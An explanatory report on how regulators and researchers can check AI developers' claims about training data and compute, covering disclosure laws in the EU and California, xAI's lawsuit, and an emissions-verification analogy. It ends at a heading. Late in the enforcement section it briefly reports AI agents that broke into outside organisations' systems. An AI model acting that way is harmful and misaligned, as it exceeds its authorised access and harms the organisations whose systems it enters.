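# Verifying developer claims about what a model was trained on

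## What a training claim says and who could check it

A training claim is a developer's statement about how it built an AI model, such as which texts and images the model learned from, which ones the developer left out, or how much computation the work took. Some of these claims appear in technical reports and some in the summaries that a few laws now require. A verifier is anyone who tries to check a claim, whether a regulator, a hired firm or an academic researcher. The verifier usually sees far less than the developer does, and a finished model contains no readable list of what went into it.

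These statements still matter to several groups. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company copied their work. Anyone who compares models by their test scores assumes that the test questions were not in the training data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that safety auditors can aim their tests better if they know, for instance, that a model was trained on a large collection of texts on exploiting software flaws.

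### One training run from start to finish

Olmo 3 is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The institute published the data, the code and the intermediate results, which few developers do. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work in enough detail for an outsider to follow.

The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam, adult sites, pages in languages other than English and pages that were too short or too long, which left 38.8 billion. About two thirds of those were exact copies of other documents. Removing the copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion web documents, under 4 percent of the original number. The team then added scientific PDFs, program code and mathematics, and decided how much of each source to use, repeating some material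 and dropping a lot of the rest.

Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and arranges the documents, usually in random order. The model receives the tokens in batches and predicts each next token. After each batch, the software measures the error in the predictions and shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights, and its batches held about 8 million tokens. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts Dante's *Divine Comedy* at roughly 125,000 tokens, so each batch was as long as about 64 copies of the poem. The main stage of training processed 5.5 trillion tokens and updated the weights more than 650,000 times.

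The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) did its own run of one stage of an earlier Olmo model's training and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, or about every 2.1 billion tokens. The training record consists of the checkpoints, the data in the order it was used, the code and the settings. Someone with enough chips could use it to repeat the run.

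In later stages, the team trained the 32-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, in two parallel runs whose results it merged, and then on another 100 billion tokens with many long documents. The team then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on smaller sets of examples of the behaviour the developer wants. For one such set, the team had a strong and a weak model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family answer the same prompts, and trained Olmo to favour the strong model's answers. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

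The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to about 100,000 problems, a program or a second model scored them, and the software adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Because the model writes them during training, a developer can't list them in advance and has to store them as the model generates them to have a complete record.

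Ettinger and colleagues say in a footnote that the Olmo data mixes they released are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. They state that the tokens are the same, but a verifier who starts from this unusually open release still has to take their word for it.

### Four kinds of claim

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists what a full set of training claims would cover: datasets and their versions, code, software environment, settings, type of chip, and start and end times. Sorting claims by what they assert is more useful to a verifier, because that determines what evidence could refute them. This gives four kinds of claim. Apertus 1.5, a model family that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in October 2026, comes with examples of all four.

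- An **inclusion claim** states that the developer used certain data. The Apertus team publishes a list of its training datasets, with versions and licences.
- An **exclusion claim** states that the developer did not use certain data, or did no further training after a certain point. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, state that they left out restrictively licensed material and the pages of website owners who object to crawling, including pages that crawlers had collected before the owner objected.
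- An **amount claim** gives a number of tokens or a quantity of training compute. Xu and colleagues report 4 trillion additional tokens for their smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger.
- A **descent claim** names the earlier models that went into a new one. Apertus 1.5 continues from the weights of Apertus 1.0.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Ettinger and colleagues put the training compute of an older Olmo model with 13 billion weights at around 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

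Claims about amount depend on what the developer counts. The Olmo team collected a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, drew a mix of 5.9 trillion from it, and stopped the main stage of the larger model at 5.5 trillion. Any of these figures could be reported as "the size of the training data". *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose from one release to the next, counts only data that directly went into building the model, not data that the developer acquired and never used. That rule gives 5.5 trillion, but it leaves open whether repeated data counts once or every time. The pool's 137 billion tokens of program code became 409 billion in the mix because most of it was repeated several times. The same is true of compute. During reinforcement learning for the larger model, 20 machines wrote answers while 8 updated the weights. Two honest developers could report quite different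 totals for that stage if one counted all 28 machines and the other only the 8.

### Why exclusion is the hardest to prove

Finding one page in the training data from a site that had opted out would refute the Apertus exclusion claim, but no single finding could confirm it. Even a verifier who read every declared dataset and found no such page would not know whether the model was also trained on undeclared data.

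*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from statistics to describe the difficulty. Precision is whether the developer really used the data it declared, and recall is whether it declared all the data it used. A verifier can test precision by sampling from the declaration, but to test recall the verifier has to know what to look for. Choi and colleagues met the same obstacle in their experiments. Some of their tests that need the least compute measure how well a model has memorised a given text, and nobody can run such a test on a text the developer has kept secret.

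A developer's claim is easier to check when it concerns one named dataset, because the verifier then has something to test. But Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* that researchers had paid little attention to this task. Most of the work has gone into membership inference, which uses statistical tests to assess whether a given text or image *was* in the training data.

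Proving an absence is feasible when the total is fixed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) relies on this for compute. If inspectors know how many chips a developer owns and can match what those chips did to declared runs, they can rule out a large undeclared run. Data has no comparable limit low enough to help. At the speed Ettinger and colleagues report, 1,960 tokens per second on each of 1,024 chips, the Olmo run took in about two million tokens a second. Training on an undeclared copy of the *Divine Comedy* would have lengthened the run by less than a tenth of a second.

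The meaning of "not used" is also unclear. Much of the web consists of copies, so a developer can exclude a newspaper's whole site and still train on articles that other people pasted into forums. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) shows that a positive result from a test for whether a document was in the training data may come from similar copies rather than that exact document. Shen and colleagues add that a language model can produce a passage word for word even when a search of its training data for overlapping strings of words finds no match. An exclusion claim is therefore only as definite as its wording about copies, excerpts and paraphrases.

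A test for undeclared data can produce a false positive, indicating that the developer used a text it did not use, or a false negative, missing a text it did use. Making a given test stricter about one error generally makes the other more common. If a publisher runs 10,000 books through a test that wrongly flags one unused book in a hundred, it should expect about 100 hits even if the developer used none of them. Checking a claim by rerunning the training involves the same trade-off, because small irregularities in the hardware keep two honest runs from ending in exactly the same weights. The verifier has to choose how large a difference to accept, and a wider margin fails fewer honest developers but lets more forgeries through.

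### What a verifier may see, and why developers resist

How much a verifier can do depends mostly on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Published text | Comparing the developer's statements with one another and with outside facts | Everyone |
| Queries | Reading the model's answers and, where the developer permits, the probabilities it assigns to tokens | Customers, outside researchers, regulators |
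| Weights | Measuring how well the model predicts any chosen text; comparing its weights with another model's | The developer; everyone, if the weights are public |
| Training record | Rerunning parts of the training and comparing the results | The developer; everyone, for a few models such as Olmo 3 |
| Data centre | Counting chips, reading their logs | The developer or the company that rents it the chips |

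Auditors call query access "black-box" and deeper access "white-box", but they disagree on whether white-box access includes training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits the term to the model's internals and classes training data as "outside-the-box". A company that promises an auditor white-box access may therefore not have promised any training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, and *AI Forensics* describes the typical outside regulator as arriving after an incident with only query access.

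Shen and colleagues describe one intermediate arrangement, a lookup service that would tell people whether a given document is in the training data. They found no law that requires such a service, and a person told "no" could not confirm the answer without seeing the data.

Competition is one reason developers have grown more secretive about their data, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over a California law on training data transparency, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). A judge refused to suspend the law during the case, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's objection to "generalizations and hypotheticals".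 xAI's appeal came before the court on 18 November 2026. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) found no published decision as of 28 November.

Copyright gives developers a more direct reason to withhold their sources, since an honest list could show copyright holders that their work was used and lead them to sue. Shen and colleagues think a developer may rationally prefer the penalty for poor disclosure to the damages that could follow full disclosure.

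Two further objections apply even if a developer has nothing to hide. Raw training data contains private information. When the Olmo team screened its remaining PDFs for sensitive personal details, it removed 4.9 percent of them, about eight million documents. Each additional person with access to weights or training systems also creates another way for someone to steal them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds this trade-off even for a company's own auditors, who lose much of their ability to vouch for a model if the company keeps them away from its most sensitive material.

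### Hash commitments

Cryptography can partly solve the secrecy problem. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file containing only the word "hello" into a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the string begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to compute a file from its string.

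A developer can make a hash commitment by publishing the hash of a dataset while keeping the dataset private. If the developer shows a verifier the file a year later, the verifier can hash it, and a match means that the file has not changed. The commitment hides only what others cannot guess. Anyone who owns a particular book can hash their own copy and compare, so a careful developer adds a secret random string to the file before hashing it.

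The match doesn't establish that the developer trained on that file. A company could prepare two datasets, one clean and one full of pirated books, publish the hash of the clean one, and train on the other. If it produced the clean dataset for inspection a year later, the hashes would still match. Tan and colleagues propose tying each claim to the hash of the released model. This prevents anyone from passing the claim off as a description of a different model, but a false claim can also carry a valid hash.

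Closing this gap requires a link between the file and the weights. Choi and colleagues have the developer compute the starting weights and the order of the data from hashes of the data, so that a different dataset would have produced a visibly different run. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have software record a hash of each batch during training. Both schemes also require somebody to rerun parts of the training, because a developer could otherwise invent the whole history.

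### Motives for misreporting

The most obvious way to lie about training is to leave something out. A developer may want to conceal copyrighted books, or test questions that raised its model's scores. It may also want to conceal distillation, because terms of use such as OpenAI's forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop competing models. A developer may also understate its compute to avoid a rule that applies only above a certain amount, and Shavit expects that some developers or governments would buy chips secretly and declare too few. A low compute figure can also make a laboratory look efficient.

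Developers also have reasons to exaggerate. Choi and colleagues consider a company that claims to have trained on more data than it did, which might impress customers. A company could similarly claim credit for safety training that it skipped. Exaggeration can even help hide undeclared data. If a developer secretly adds some data and drops an equal amount of the data it declared, the total still matches its claim, and a check for unusually large changes in the weights may find nothing odd.

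Developers may also declare too much out of caution. Shen and colleagues note that when American food producers had to declare sesame, more products listed it, because listing it was less risky than leaving it out. A developer who names thousands of possible sources is similarly hard to accuse of an omission, but readers learn very little from the list.

Shavit and Choi et al. both assume a developer that will lie only if it expects to get away with it, which cryptographers call a covert adversary. A check can deter such a developer without catching every false claim, as long as the chance of being caught and the penalty are high enough that lying isn't worth the risk.

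## What the law requires developers to declare and what they have published

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and California's AB 2013 covers generative AI. The AI Act also requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes a set amount. Neither law requires anyone to check that a declaration is true.

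### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 and has no exception for open-source models. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

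The form covers every stage of training, but the detail it requires depends heavily on where the data came from.

| Origin of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Yes or no, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
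| Other private datasets | Names, if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer collected | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content |
| Users of the developer's products | Yes or no, and which products |
| Outputs of other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market; otherwise some information about them |
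| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in words |

All four kinds of training claim appear in the form. For example, naming a dataset is an inclusion claim, and answering "No" beside user data is an exclusion claim. Naming a model that the developer fine-tuned or distilled from is a descent claim.

For amounts, the developer only has to tick one of three ranges, which for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The three Olmo 3 figures, from 5.5 to 9.3 trillion, all fall in the middle range, so the dispute over which of them to count doesn't affect the answer. But the range is so wide that it gives little information: a developer with 5 billion tokens could claim a thousand times as many and still tick the same box. Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own version of the form, wanted precise quantities. In *A Step Forward,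 But Not Far Enough*, it lists the ranges among the ways the Commission weakened the idea.

The list of domain names is the part most useful to a publisher, but it leaves out nine domains in ten. A company that collected pages from a million domains would list 100,000, and the owner of a small site not on the list couldn't tell whether the company had used it. Small companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The notice recommends, but does not require, that developers tell owners of unlisted sites, on request, whether they used content from a given domain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises rightsholders "detailed descriptions of both public and private datasets", which seems inconsistent with a form that requires only a yes or no on licensed data.

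Under the notice, developers are to complete the form in good faith. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, *may* verify whether a developer has filled it in correctly, and can demand corrections. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the notice rules out any work-by-work assessment and any check on whether a developer used specific content, so the office would not search for a collection of pirated novels that a developer had illegally concealed. The notice refers rightsholders who suspect an omission to mediation or the courts.

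### The compute thresholds

The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, about 25 times the compute used to train the older Olmo model with 13 billion weights. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists adversarial testing and incident reporting among the duties that follow. Commission guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose.

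Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the upper compute threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue in the same notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The developer calculates the compute itself, and may estimate it from its chips' running time or from the size of the model and its data. The Commission can designate a model if it learns of one that nobody notified, but the Act doesn't require it to recompute the figures it receives. A developer that fails to notify faces the same maximum fine as one that publishes an inadequate summary of its training data.

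The public summary has no field for compute. Developers must record it in a separate technical file, which also describes how they obtained and selected their data. They must give this file to the AI Office on request, although open-source models below the upper threshold are exempt. The file is a better starting point for a verifier than the summary, but outsiders can't see it, and it is still the developer's own account.

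### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. It does exempt systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal body. As Popular AI sets out, developers must post a "high-level summary" on their own websites that covers:

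1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are enough
4. the kinds of data points
5. whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is all in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
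9. whether and why the developer cleaned or altered it
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

There is no official form, and the law doesn't require developers to disclose training compute, a list of websites or the names of the models that produced synthetic data. A developer can answer several of the questions with "Publicly available internet data, some of it under copyright", which is true of almost every large language model.

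AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, provides for no audits and sets no penalty of its own. Shen and colleagues expect enforcement to run through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The total penalty for a false summary would depend on how many violations a court finds in it. Private parties can sue under the same law, but they have to show that they lost money because of the missing or false disclosure. Any harm to an author whose book is in the data would come from the copying instead, so the author would do better to sue for copyright infringement. California's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

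Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the distance between a duty to disclose and the means of enforcing it. Their paper is a policy analysis and does not measure AI developers. Its evidence comes from American food labels, which had inspired many proposals for "nutrition facts" about datasets. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples of food products and found that 48 percent misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped using random sampling to verify labels. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained two court injunctions over misleading labels. Competitors did some of the enforcement themselves. The juice company POM Wonderful took Coca-Cola to court over its pomegranate claims while a federal agency was investigating POM's own claims about preventing disease.

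Food inspectors had advantages that verifiers of training claims lack. They could buy the product in a shop and have a laboratory measure its vitamin C directly. They also worked for agencies with many scientists, whereas Shen and colleagues doubt that the consumer-protection and privacy agencies have the AI expertise to investigate a misleading summary. The 48 percent figure suggests that a mandatory label is weak evidence of what is in a product when inspections are rare. We can't use it to estimate how many training summaries are false, because vitamins degrade in storage and a company can misstate vitamin content by accident.

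### What developers have published

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Mozilla, was the first systematic look at the EU summaries. It divides the Commission's form into 242 items, such as whether the developer gives a contact address. The researchers scored each item 0, 0.5 or 1 and gave the important ones more weight. Each item counts towards one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. One person scored each document, and a second reviewed the scores rather than scoring it independently.

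A search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. It found four elsewhere, along with a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled a summary but was not presented as one.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
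| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Phi-4 was the only failure. Microsoft answered the question of whether the training data included public datasets by writing that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that if small teams of researchers can complete the form, well-funded laboratories can too.

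These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. "Correctness" is one of the six qualities, but the evaluators scored it by reading the document and had no procedure for checking the document against the training data. The method also favours a false "No", because the evaluators dropped the follow-up items whenever a developer answered no, to avoid penalising it for questions that didn't apply. A company that trained on its users' chats and denied it would get full marks for that section, while one that admitted it in vague terms would lose some. Bria AI scored well partly because it said it used only licensed data, about which the form asks very little.

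Other surveys from that winter also found that the large companies had disclosed little. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of openness. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that the index's December 2025 edition placed the composition of training data, and especially how developers acquire it, among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. The same month, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized the release of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without a meaningful summary. Google's document for Gemini 3 Pro listed broad categories such as AI-generated data. OpenAI's summary under the California law is similarly broad. It covers the company's systems together and, as Orr notes, gives copyright holders no way to tell whether their work is included.

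Developers published many more summaries once fines became possible. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the Dublin group had found 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing. By early December, the running table in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, of which the group had graded 64. The table now includes summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and covers models released in the autumn, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer with a summary in August, but ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek have since published theirs.

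The prospect of fines increased the number of summaries more than it improved their content. GPT-6 Astra's summary has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Fable 5.1's has a C and a D+. The only developers with an A or A+ for transparency are Pleias, OpenLLM France, Aleph Alpha and the Swiss AI Initiative, though the Initiative's newer Apertus 1.5 received a B+. The table also lists 46 models without a summary, 14 of them Google's. The total of 46 is preliminary because the Commission lets one summary cover several models and the group isn't always sure which models count as separate.

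The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) identifies faults in the summaries that matter more to a verifier than the grades do. As of August, no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the form explicitly calls for them. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Common Crawl publishes a new collection every few weeks, so nobody can look up whether a page was in the one used without knowing the version. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain filters for illegal content. Such statements are nearly impossible to prove false, so a company whose lawyers worry about misstatements has good reason to write them.

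### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and dealt with security and outside testing. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that these companies had not published the training summary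 or had not answered earlier informal questions. A developer that had answered those questions and published a complete but false summary would not have met either criterion.

A misleading answer to a Commission request carries a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). A company that doesn't reply risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request. The AI Office can also ask narrower questions than those on the public form, such as which Common Crawl versions a company used, and narrow answers are easier to refute.

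The AI Office would still need a reason to doubt the answer. That reason may come from the office's complaint and whistleblower tools, whose launch Mätzler describes. Employees who assembled the data are among the few people who can immediately recognise an omission. False declarations may also surface years later, for example in a lawsuit, and the Commission is preparing for slow cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year deadline for a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

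Most later news has been about other matters. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the requests Virkkunen discussed in October were about AI agents that had broken into outside organisations' systems. In early December the AI Accountability Lab still described the office as investigating compliance with the summary rules.

### xAI's case against the California law

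xAI's lawsuit against California's attorney general, *xAI v. Bonta*, could decide how much detail an American state may demand. The company makes two main arguments. The first is that forcing it to publish trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. In its view even a partial list of sources would tip off rivals about what to collect. The second is that the law compels xAI to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok. Under the First Amendment that would call for strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI also considers the law too vague to follow.

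California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like many others that companies have to make, and should be judged under a more lenient test. They help people compare systems and judge where a model's biases might come from. The state points out that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, so even a ruling for xAI would leave the constitutional questions open. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Meanwhile, developers must still publish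 the summaries.

The summaries California requires contain little detail. This gives the state its best argument in court, because it can plausibly deny that they reveal trade secrets, but it is also the law's main weakness as a check on developers. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing may learn a dataset's name and collection period from a summary, according to Popular AI, but would then have to investigate further. If the state required enough detail to answer the illustrator's question, xAI's trade-secret argument would be much stronger.

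### Presuming that a work was used

Some lawmakers want to change who bears the burden of proof in copyright suits against developers. Normally a copyright holder who sues must show that the developer copied the work, but the evidence is on the developer's servers. A case before the EU's highest court, in which the Hungarian publisher Like Company is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot, illustrates the difficulty. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advises the judges to dismiss the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Szpunar was willing to presume, however, that the chatbot had used the articles to answer users' questions.

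California's AB 412 would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the information needed to do this often doesn't exist. Copyright arises without registration, and web pages rarely include reliable ownership information for each text and picture.

A rebuttable presumption of use avoids the need for a list. If the copyright holder showed some sign that the work was used, such as a visit to the site by the developer's crawler or passages reproduced by the model, the court would assume use unless the developer disproved it. In December 2025, French senators introduced a bill to create such a presumption, and in March 2026 the European Parliament called for one in a non-binding resolution.

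The argument for the presumption is that only the developer can produce the evidence, so missing evidence should count against it. The presumption would also reward developers for keeping good training records, which they could let a court's expert search. At present, a company may be better off not knowing exactly what it used.

The argument against the presumption is that the developer would have to prove that a work was not used in training, and even an honest developer could only make its denial plausible. The presumption's effect would depend heavily on how strong the initial evidence has to be. If one positive result from a statistical test were enough, a publisher with a large catalogue could trigger the presumption through false positives alone. A court that applied the presumption would also be deciding who pays without establishing what was in the training data.

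## Accredited verifiers in emissions trading and their counterparts in AI

The AI Act and AB 2013 leave training summaries unchecked, but the EU has long required checks on companies' emissions reports. The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) makes power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies pay for the greenhouse gases they emit. For each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another gas, a company must surrender one allowance, a tradable permit. A company saves the price of an allowance for every tonne it leaves out of its report, so it has an incentive to under-report. The EU therefore requires companies to hire an accredited verifier, a private firm that a public body has approved to check such reports.

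### A cement works through one year

An imaginary cement works emits 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. Before the year begins, a national authority has to approve its monitoring plan. Under the consolidated Regulation 2018/2066 (European Union, 2025), the plan describes how the operator will measure each source of emissions on the site, who is responsible for the figures and where the records are. The operator also submits an assessment of where errors could arise and how its own checks would catch them. The operator needs new approval for any significant change, such as a new fuel or measurement method. These approvals prevent it from choosing whichever method gives the lowest total after seeing the year's figures.

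The works calculates its emissions from what goes into the kiln, though it could instead install instruments in its chimney to measure the gas flowing out continuously. It started the year with 8,000 tonnes of coal in the yard, received 62,000 and had 10,000 left at the end, so it burned 60,000. At about 26 gigajoules per tonne, that is 1,560 terajoules. Coal releases about 95 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule, which gives 148,200 tonnes if all the carbon burns. The rest of the 400,000 tonnes comes from limestone, which gives off carbon dioxide in the heat of the kiln.

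The operator can weigh the coal on its own scales, whose calibration it must check at least once a year. It can also rely on the supplier's invoices if the two companies are independent of each other and the invoices are at least as accurate as the scales and less open to error.

The regulation also limits how much precision the authority can demand. Suppose better scales would reduce the uncertainty in the coal figure from 2.5 to 1.5 percent. The regulation values each tonne at €80, so an improvement of 1 percent of 148,200 tonnes is worth about €119,000 a year. If the scales would cost more than that, the operator can refuse them as an unreasonable expense.

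After the year ends, the operator writes its annual report and the verifier checks it under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018). The verifier starts with a risk analysis, assessing how prone each figure is to error and how likely the operator's own checks are to miss a mistake. A laboratory result copied into a spreadsheet by hand, for example, needs more attention than a coal figure from one well-kept weighbridge.

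The verifier then traces the reported total back to the original records, such as weighbridge tickets and laboratory results, and redoes the calculations. It compares the figures with outside records and asks the operator to explain any unusual jump between years. If the risk analysis justifies it, the verifier may test a sample of the records. When the sample contains an error, the verifier must find the cause and decide whether to test more.

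During the site visit, the verifier inspects the measuring equipment, interviews staff and looks for sources of emissions that the plan leaves out. An operator would have trouble hiding a second kiln from someone walking around the site. The verifier can skip the visit at some simple or remote sites, but not in its first year with a client and not three years in a row.

The operator must correct the errors the verifier reports. Someone at the verifier's firm who took no part in the verification then reviews the whole file, and the firm issues its opinion. The firm can approve the report as satisfactory, or refuse because important errors remain or the operator provided too little evidence.

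According to the European Commission's *Annual compliance cycle*, the works must submit the verified report by 31 March 2027 and surrender its allowances by 30 September. In Ireland, operators also owe the EPA, the country's environmental regulator, an improvement report by 30 June if the verifier left any issues unresolved. A works that surrendered only 390,000 allowances for its 400,000 tonnes would pay a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne, or €1 million before adjustment for inflation. The authorities also publish the names of penalised companies.

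### Who pays the verifier and who supervises it

The operator chooses and pays the verifier. Under the European Commission's rules, the contract must let the verifier charge for extra time if it finds errors or if the operator's records are more complicated than expected. With a fixed fee, each problem the verifier looked into would reduce its profit.

A national accreditation body decides which firms may act as verifiers. Its assessors read a sample of each firm's past files and watch its staff carry out verifications. Accreditation lasts at most five years, and the assessors repeat both checks every year. The body must suspend a firm or narrow its accreditation after a serious breach of the rules, and must withdraw the accreditation if the firm deliberately gave false information. The body must be independent of the verifiers it assesses, and it can't sell verification or consulting services.

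A verifier may not own the company it checks, belong to it, or have helped to write its monitoring plan. It must also be independent of any business that trades allowances. Under an amendment that applies from 2021, a lead auditor who has verified the same plant for five years in a row must stop verifying it for three years. The rule applies only to the individual auditor, so the firm can keep the client indefinitely by sending someone else. A firm that refuses to approve a report still risks losing next year's contract, and researchers have measured the effects of this incentive in a field experiment.

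### Reasonable assurance and the materiality threshold

The verifier's opinion has to give "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as "a high but not absolute level of assurance" without giving a probability. The verifier has to state positively that the report is free from material misstatement. Saying that it found no errors is not enough, because a verifier that checked very little could say the same.

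A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, excluding the permitted imprecision of a properly calibrated scale. Whether a misstatement is material depends mainly on a materiality threshold, the size of error above which the verifier must refuse to approve the report. The threshold is 5 percent of reported emissions for plants that emit up to 500,000 tonnes a year and 2 percent for larger ones.

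| | Smaller works | Larger works |
|---|---|---|
| Reported emissions | 400,000 tonnes | 600,000 tonnes |
| Threshold | 5% | 2% |
| Largest error below the threshold | 20,000 tonnes | 12,000 tonnes |
| Value at €80 a tonne | €1.6 million | €960,000 |

The larger works is allowed a smaller error in tonnes as well as in percentage terms. If each left an error of 15,000 tonnes uncorrected, the verifier could approve the smaller works' report but not the larger one's. Errors are added together, so the verifier could not approve the smaller works' report if it had three uncorrected omissions of 8,000 tonnes each. A plant's size category depends on its average emissions over the previous trading period, which lasts several years, so one unusual year need not change it.

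The operator must correct every error the verifier reports, even those below the 5 percent threshold, so the threshold matters only for errors that remain. A verifier may still treat a smaller remaining error as material because of its nature or circumstances. The definition of a material error also covers any error that could change how the authority treats the report. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025), which extended the system to new kinds of report, explains that some small errors count because they might otherwise be ignored.

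### Carrying the system over to a training run

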